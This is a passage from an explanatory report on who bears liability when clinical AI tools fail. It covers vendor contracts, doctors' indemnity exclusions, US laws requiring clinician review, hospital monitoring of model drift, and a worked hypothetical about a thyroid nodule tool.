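Some contracts also stop customers from talking about flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. The American Medical Association wants insurers to refuse payment for AI sold with these gag clauses, and wants whoever imposes or enforces one to assume liability for any harm. Such clauses are particularly damaging for AI because one hospital might see only a handful of odd results and miss a fault that twenty hospitals would recognize by comparing theirs.

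In *Accelerating AI in the NHS*, the law firm Capsticks advises healthcare providers to define in the contract who is liable if the system fails or a patient is harmed. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a four-doctor practice that accepts an AI scribe's terms on a website probably can't. Contracts are usually confidential, so it's hard to tell how often buyers get better terms or whether vendors pay when they are liable.

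### What a doctor's own cover leaves out

Doctors may also have their own insurance or belong to an organisation that defends them. Medical Protection's *New position* (2025) sets out when the organisation will help members who use AI. A human must oversee the AI and have final authority over decisions. Members must comply with national rules and shouldn't rely on AI to give treatment outside their normal scope of practice.

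A doctor might breach that last condition by starting an unfamiliar treatment based on a chatbot's answer to a question outside their specialty, but not just by asking the question.

Medical Protection excludes matters arising from fully autonomous AI. It also excludes product liability claims, including any that arise from a system's "failure, defects, or technical limitations". The product liability exclusion makes sense for a doctor who designs or sells software, but it's less clear how it applies to one who only uses it. If a GP follows a wrong warfarin recommendation, the patient will probably allege careless prescribing, which is the sort of claim members expect help with. But the claim also arises, in a sense, from a limitation of the software. Medical Protection could remove the doubt by stating that it covers members for negligent reliance on a defective tool.

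An insurance policy may not mention AI at all, a gap that Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* raises. This may help a doctor whose broad policy covers negligent care whatever tools were involved, but it may hurt a hospital or a vendor, because an insurer can add an exclusion at renewal. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies don't normally cover malpractice, but a vendor that has promised to indemnify a hospital may be relying on one to do so.

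Terms like Medical Protection's bind the people who accept them and give doctors a financial reason to stay involved in AI decisions, but they don't account for whether doctors have time to do so. A radiologist who approves 200 scans an hour at the software's suggestion has final authority only formally. In the Córdoba screening design, nobody reads the low-risk scans, so a radiologist working there on similar terms would want the programme to cover any claim over an unread scan.

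### Laws that reserve decisions for clinicians

American lawmakers have been quicker to say that a clinician must decide than to say who pays.

| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's rules for private plans | Plans must consider the individual patient, and a suitable health professional must review a denial on medical grounds | In effect since January 2024 |
| California's SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified professional must make an insurer's decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds | In effect since January 2025 |
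| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates | In effect since August 2025 |
| Texas's SB 1188 | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell patients and review the records it creates | In effect since September 2025 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Developers must let the person overseeing a high-risk system override and stop it | Not yet applicable to AI in medical devices |

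The laws on insurers respond to disputes like the one over nH Predict. They keep a program from denying care by itself, but a reviewer with a target to meet can still make the formal decision while seldom disagreeing with the program. California's law would help more if regulators checked how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the program.

The Texas law confirms that doctors may use AI and requires them to review the records it produces. This requirement may protect patients, but it also gives a plaintiff's lawyer a statute to cite if the doctor missed something. The law doesn't give doctors more time or make hospitals share the cost.

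None of these American laws gives a bedside nurse the right to override an alert. National Nurses United has campaigned for nurses to be able to use their own judgement over an algorithm's. For now, nurses rely on more general protections, such as California's ban on hospitals retaliating against staff who report suspected unsafe care. That ban would help a nurse who complained about a sepsis protocol, but it might not help one who refused to follow it. A useful override law would need to let a nurse with a documented clinical reason pause the protocol until a doctor has seen the patient. For suspected sepsis, it would also have to set how quickly the doctor must come.

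The Virginia General Assembly's *AI in Healthcare* recommends requiring hospitals to report serious incidents and train the people who oversee AI, and clarifying who is responsible for what. These are proposals and don't protect anyone yet.

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association adopted new policies on AI that deal largely with insurers. The association opposes using AI as a substitute for physicians' review of coverage decisions, according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. It also wants insurers' tools audited every year and after any significant change to the model, training data or clinical guidelines. Hospitals could usefully apply the same schedule to their own tools.

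### Measures a hospital can take itself

Hospitals can act without waiting for legislation. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare suggested that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation.

The strongest case is for local testing, in which a hospital runs the tool on its own past patients before anyone acts on the output. This could have exposed the problem with the X-ray algorithm, and it would show a hospital that it needs a different sepsis threshold from its neighbour's. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) similarly argues for asking whether a system is safe in a particular place, for a particular purpose and with the people who will use it. The Health Innovation Network wants national platforms to test algorithms independently. These would save small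 hospitals a lot of work, but a national test can't determine the right threshold for each site.

A tool that passes can still get worse. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree sells AI monitoring to the NHS, says in the government's announcement of the commission's report that performance can change once systems are in routine use. He has a commercial interest, but the Wisconsin scribe team also planned for such changes. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record what they measure, which thresholds should prompt action and how staff can escalate a concern. The hospital pays for this work, and commissioners discussed whether providers could do it, according to the minutes of the National AI Commission.

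Gold's proposal, submitted to the American Medical Association's medical staff section in April 2026, would add regular case review. It recommends that hospitals hold physician-led meetings weekly, fortnightly or monthly. Doctors would review the outcomes of "all patients" whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting, and look at delayed consequences of earlier care. The association's announcement of its new policies doesn't mention the proposal. Even if delegates had adopted it, it would not have required hospitals to hold the meetings.

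Reviewing every patient would take a lot of doctors' time. If AI contributed to the care of 200 patients in a department in one week, and ten doctors together discussed each patient for two minutes, the meeting would last almost seven hours and take up about 67 hours of doctors' time. Discussing a sample of 20 patients would take 40 minutes.

A small sample can't reliably detect drift, however. If an update raised the share of harmless thyroid cysts that the tool flags from 5% to 10%, 20 harmless cysts reviewed at a meeting would include an average of two false flags instead of one. But two or more would appear about a quarter of the time even without the update. Among 1,000 harmless cysts, the count would rise from about 50 to about 100, which is very unlikely to be chance. So a hospital needs automatic counts to detect a change and case review to find out why a doctor accepted a bad flag.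 The meetings would be most useful if they focused on disagreements, near misses and cases where a patient was harmed, plus a few random cases to catch unreported problems.

Clinicians could also vote on which tools to adopt. A vote would give them a say before the hospital rebuilt its appointments around a tool, which an override can't do. Nurses would need votes on the tools they use, and the result would have to bind managers. A hospital might later say its staff had chosen the tool and should accept it, so they should also be able to vote to withdraw it. No trial appears to have tested such votes. The closest evidence comes from the Kenyan clinics, where staff adjusted the thresholds with feedback from clinicians and red alerts became less common.

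All of this takes time, which volunteers at many hospitals now give unpaid. Based on the earlier account of a clinic day, AI might save a clinician about 12 minutes a day. For twenty clinicians, that adds up to 20 hours over a five-day week. Paying one of them for a half-day of oversight a week would use about a fifth of that time. This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the savings are real and that the hospital hasn't already filled the time with more patients. Still, it suggests that a hospital that claims large savings from AI can afford to pay someone to oversee it.

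### Developers who carry the liability

The American Medical Association thinks developers of autonomous tools for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failure and misdiagnosis. It says they should accept this liability in their agreements with users and hold medical liability insurance.

Digital Diagnostics says it takes responsibility for the diagnostic performance of its system, LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), and carries malpractice insurance. The system examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, and in 2018 the FDA allowed it to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Most family doctors don't read retinal photographs, so they couldn't reasonably check the result and would have little reason to buy the system if they were held responsible for it.

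The promise is practical because the system answers only one question about one kind of image, so an insurer can estimate how often it will be wrong. If a tool led to one paid claim of $500,000 in every 100,000 examinations, the insurer would need to collect at least $5 per examination. The company would presumably add this to the price, so the clinic or its payer would bear the cost in small, predictable amounts. A company selling a general chatbot would find the risk much harder to estimate because it can't know what doctors will ask.

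A patient's protection also depends on which errors the developer agrees to pay for. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the retinal system detected about 87% of the patients who had the disease at the level it was meant to find. At that rate, it misses about 13 in every 100. If the developer pays only when the system performs worse than promised, those 13 may have no claim. If it pays for any missed case that leads to harm, it acts more like an insurer, and the patient is better protected. In either case, the clinic remains responsible for taking usable photographs and referring patients who test positive.

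Developers of decision support rarely have the same reason to make such a promise, because a clinician decides whether to act on the output. A reasonable buyer would ask the company which errors it expects clinicians to catch, how often they catch them, and whether the company will pay for the ones they miss.

### One thyroid tool, from purchase to claim

Suppose two NHS trusts buy the same thyroid tool. Each scans 1,000 harmless cysts a month, and at first the tool wrongly flags 50 of them. All the figures are invented.

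| | Weak arrangements | Strong arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The trust relies on the vendor's accuracy figures | The trust tests the tool on its own stored scans, and clinicians vote to adopt it |
| Contract | The vendor pays at most £40,000 per claim and may update the tool without notice | The vendor pays its full share, carries insurance to match and announces updates |
| Daily use | Appointments stay the same length, and only overrides need a written reason | Doctors get extra time for flagged nodules and record a view before seeing the flag |
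| Monitoring | Nobody counts the flags | The trust counts them monthly and can switch the tool off |

An update then doubles the false flags to 100 a month. The trust with strong arrangements retests the tool but misses the problem, because its stored scans came from an older ultrasound machine. The monthly count reveals the problem, and the trust switches the tool off after about 50 extra false flags. At the other trust, the update runs for six months and produces about 300 extra.

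At both trusts, an endocrinologist follows one of those flags during the first month. As in the earlier example, the biopsy is inconclusive, and surgery leaves the patient hoarse. Each claim costs £300,000, and a court finds the doctor was negligent but the vendor caused 60% of the loss. Under the weak contract, the vendor pays £40,000 and the NHS pays £260,000. Under the strong one, the vendor pays £180,000 and the NHS pays £120,000.

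The money makes little direct difference to the endocrinologist, because NHS indemnity covers her at both trusts. The investigation may affect her more. At the first trust, the record shows only a flag and a biopsy. Nobody knows that false alarms had doubled, so the investigators concentrate on why she deferred to the machine. At the second, they can see which version was running, that it was producing twice the usual number of false flags, and that she first thought the nodule was benign. The record of her first opinion is awkward for her, since she abandoned a correct view, but it helps the trust understand how the update led to her mistake. An American doctor working as an independent contractor would have more to lose, because the patient might sue her personally and her own insurer might have to pay.

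A strong contract with the vendor helps a clinician much less if the tool is right and she overrides it, because the vendor then owes nothing. For these cases she needs extra time, a colleague who can look at the scan when she and the tool disagree, and a record of her clinical reason for the override. She also needs her NHS trust to judge the override by what she could have known that day, unlike the Shenzhen hospital, whose rule makes a clinician liable for any harm after overriding a correct recommendation. A trust could promise this at little cost, because the NHS would pay the claim anyway if a court found her negligent.
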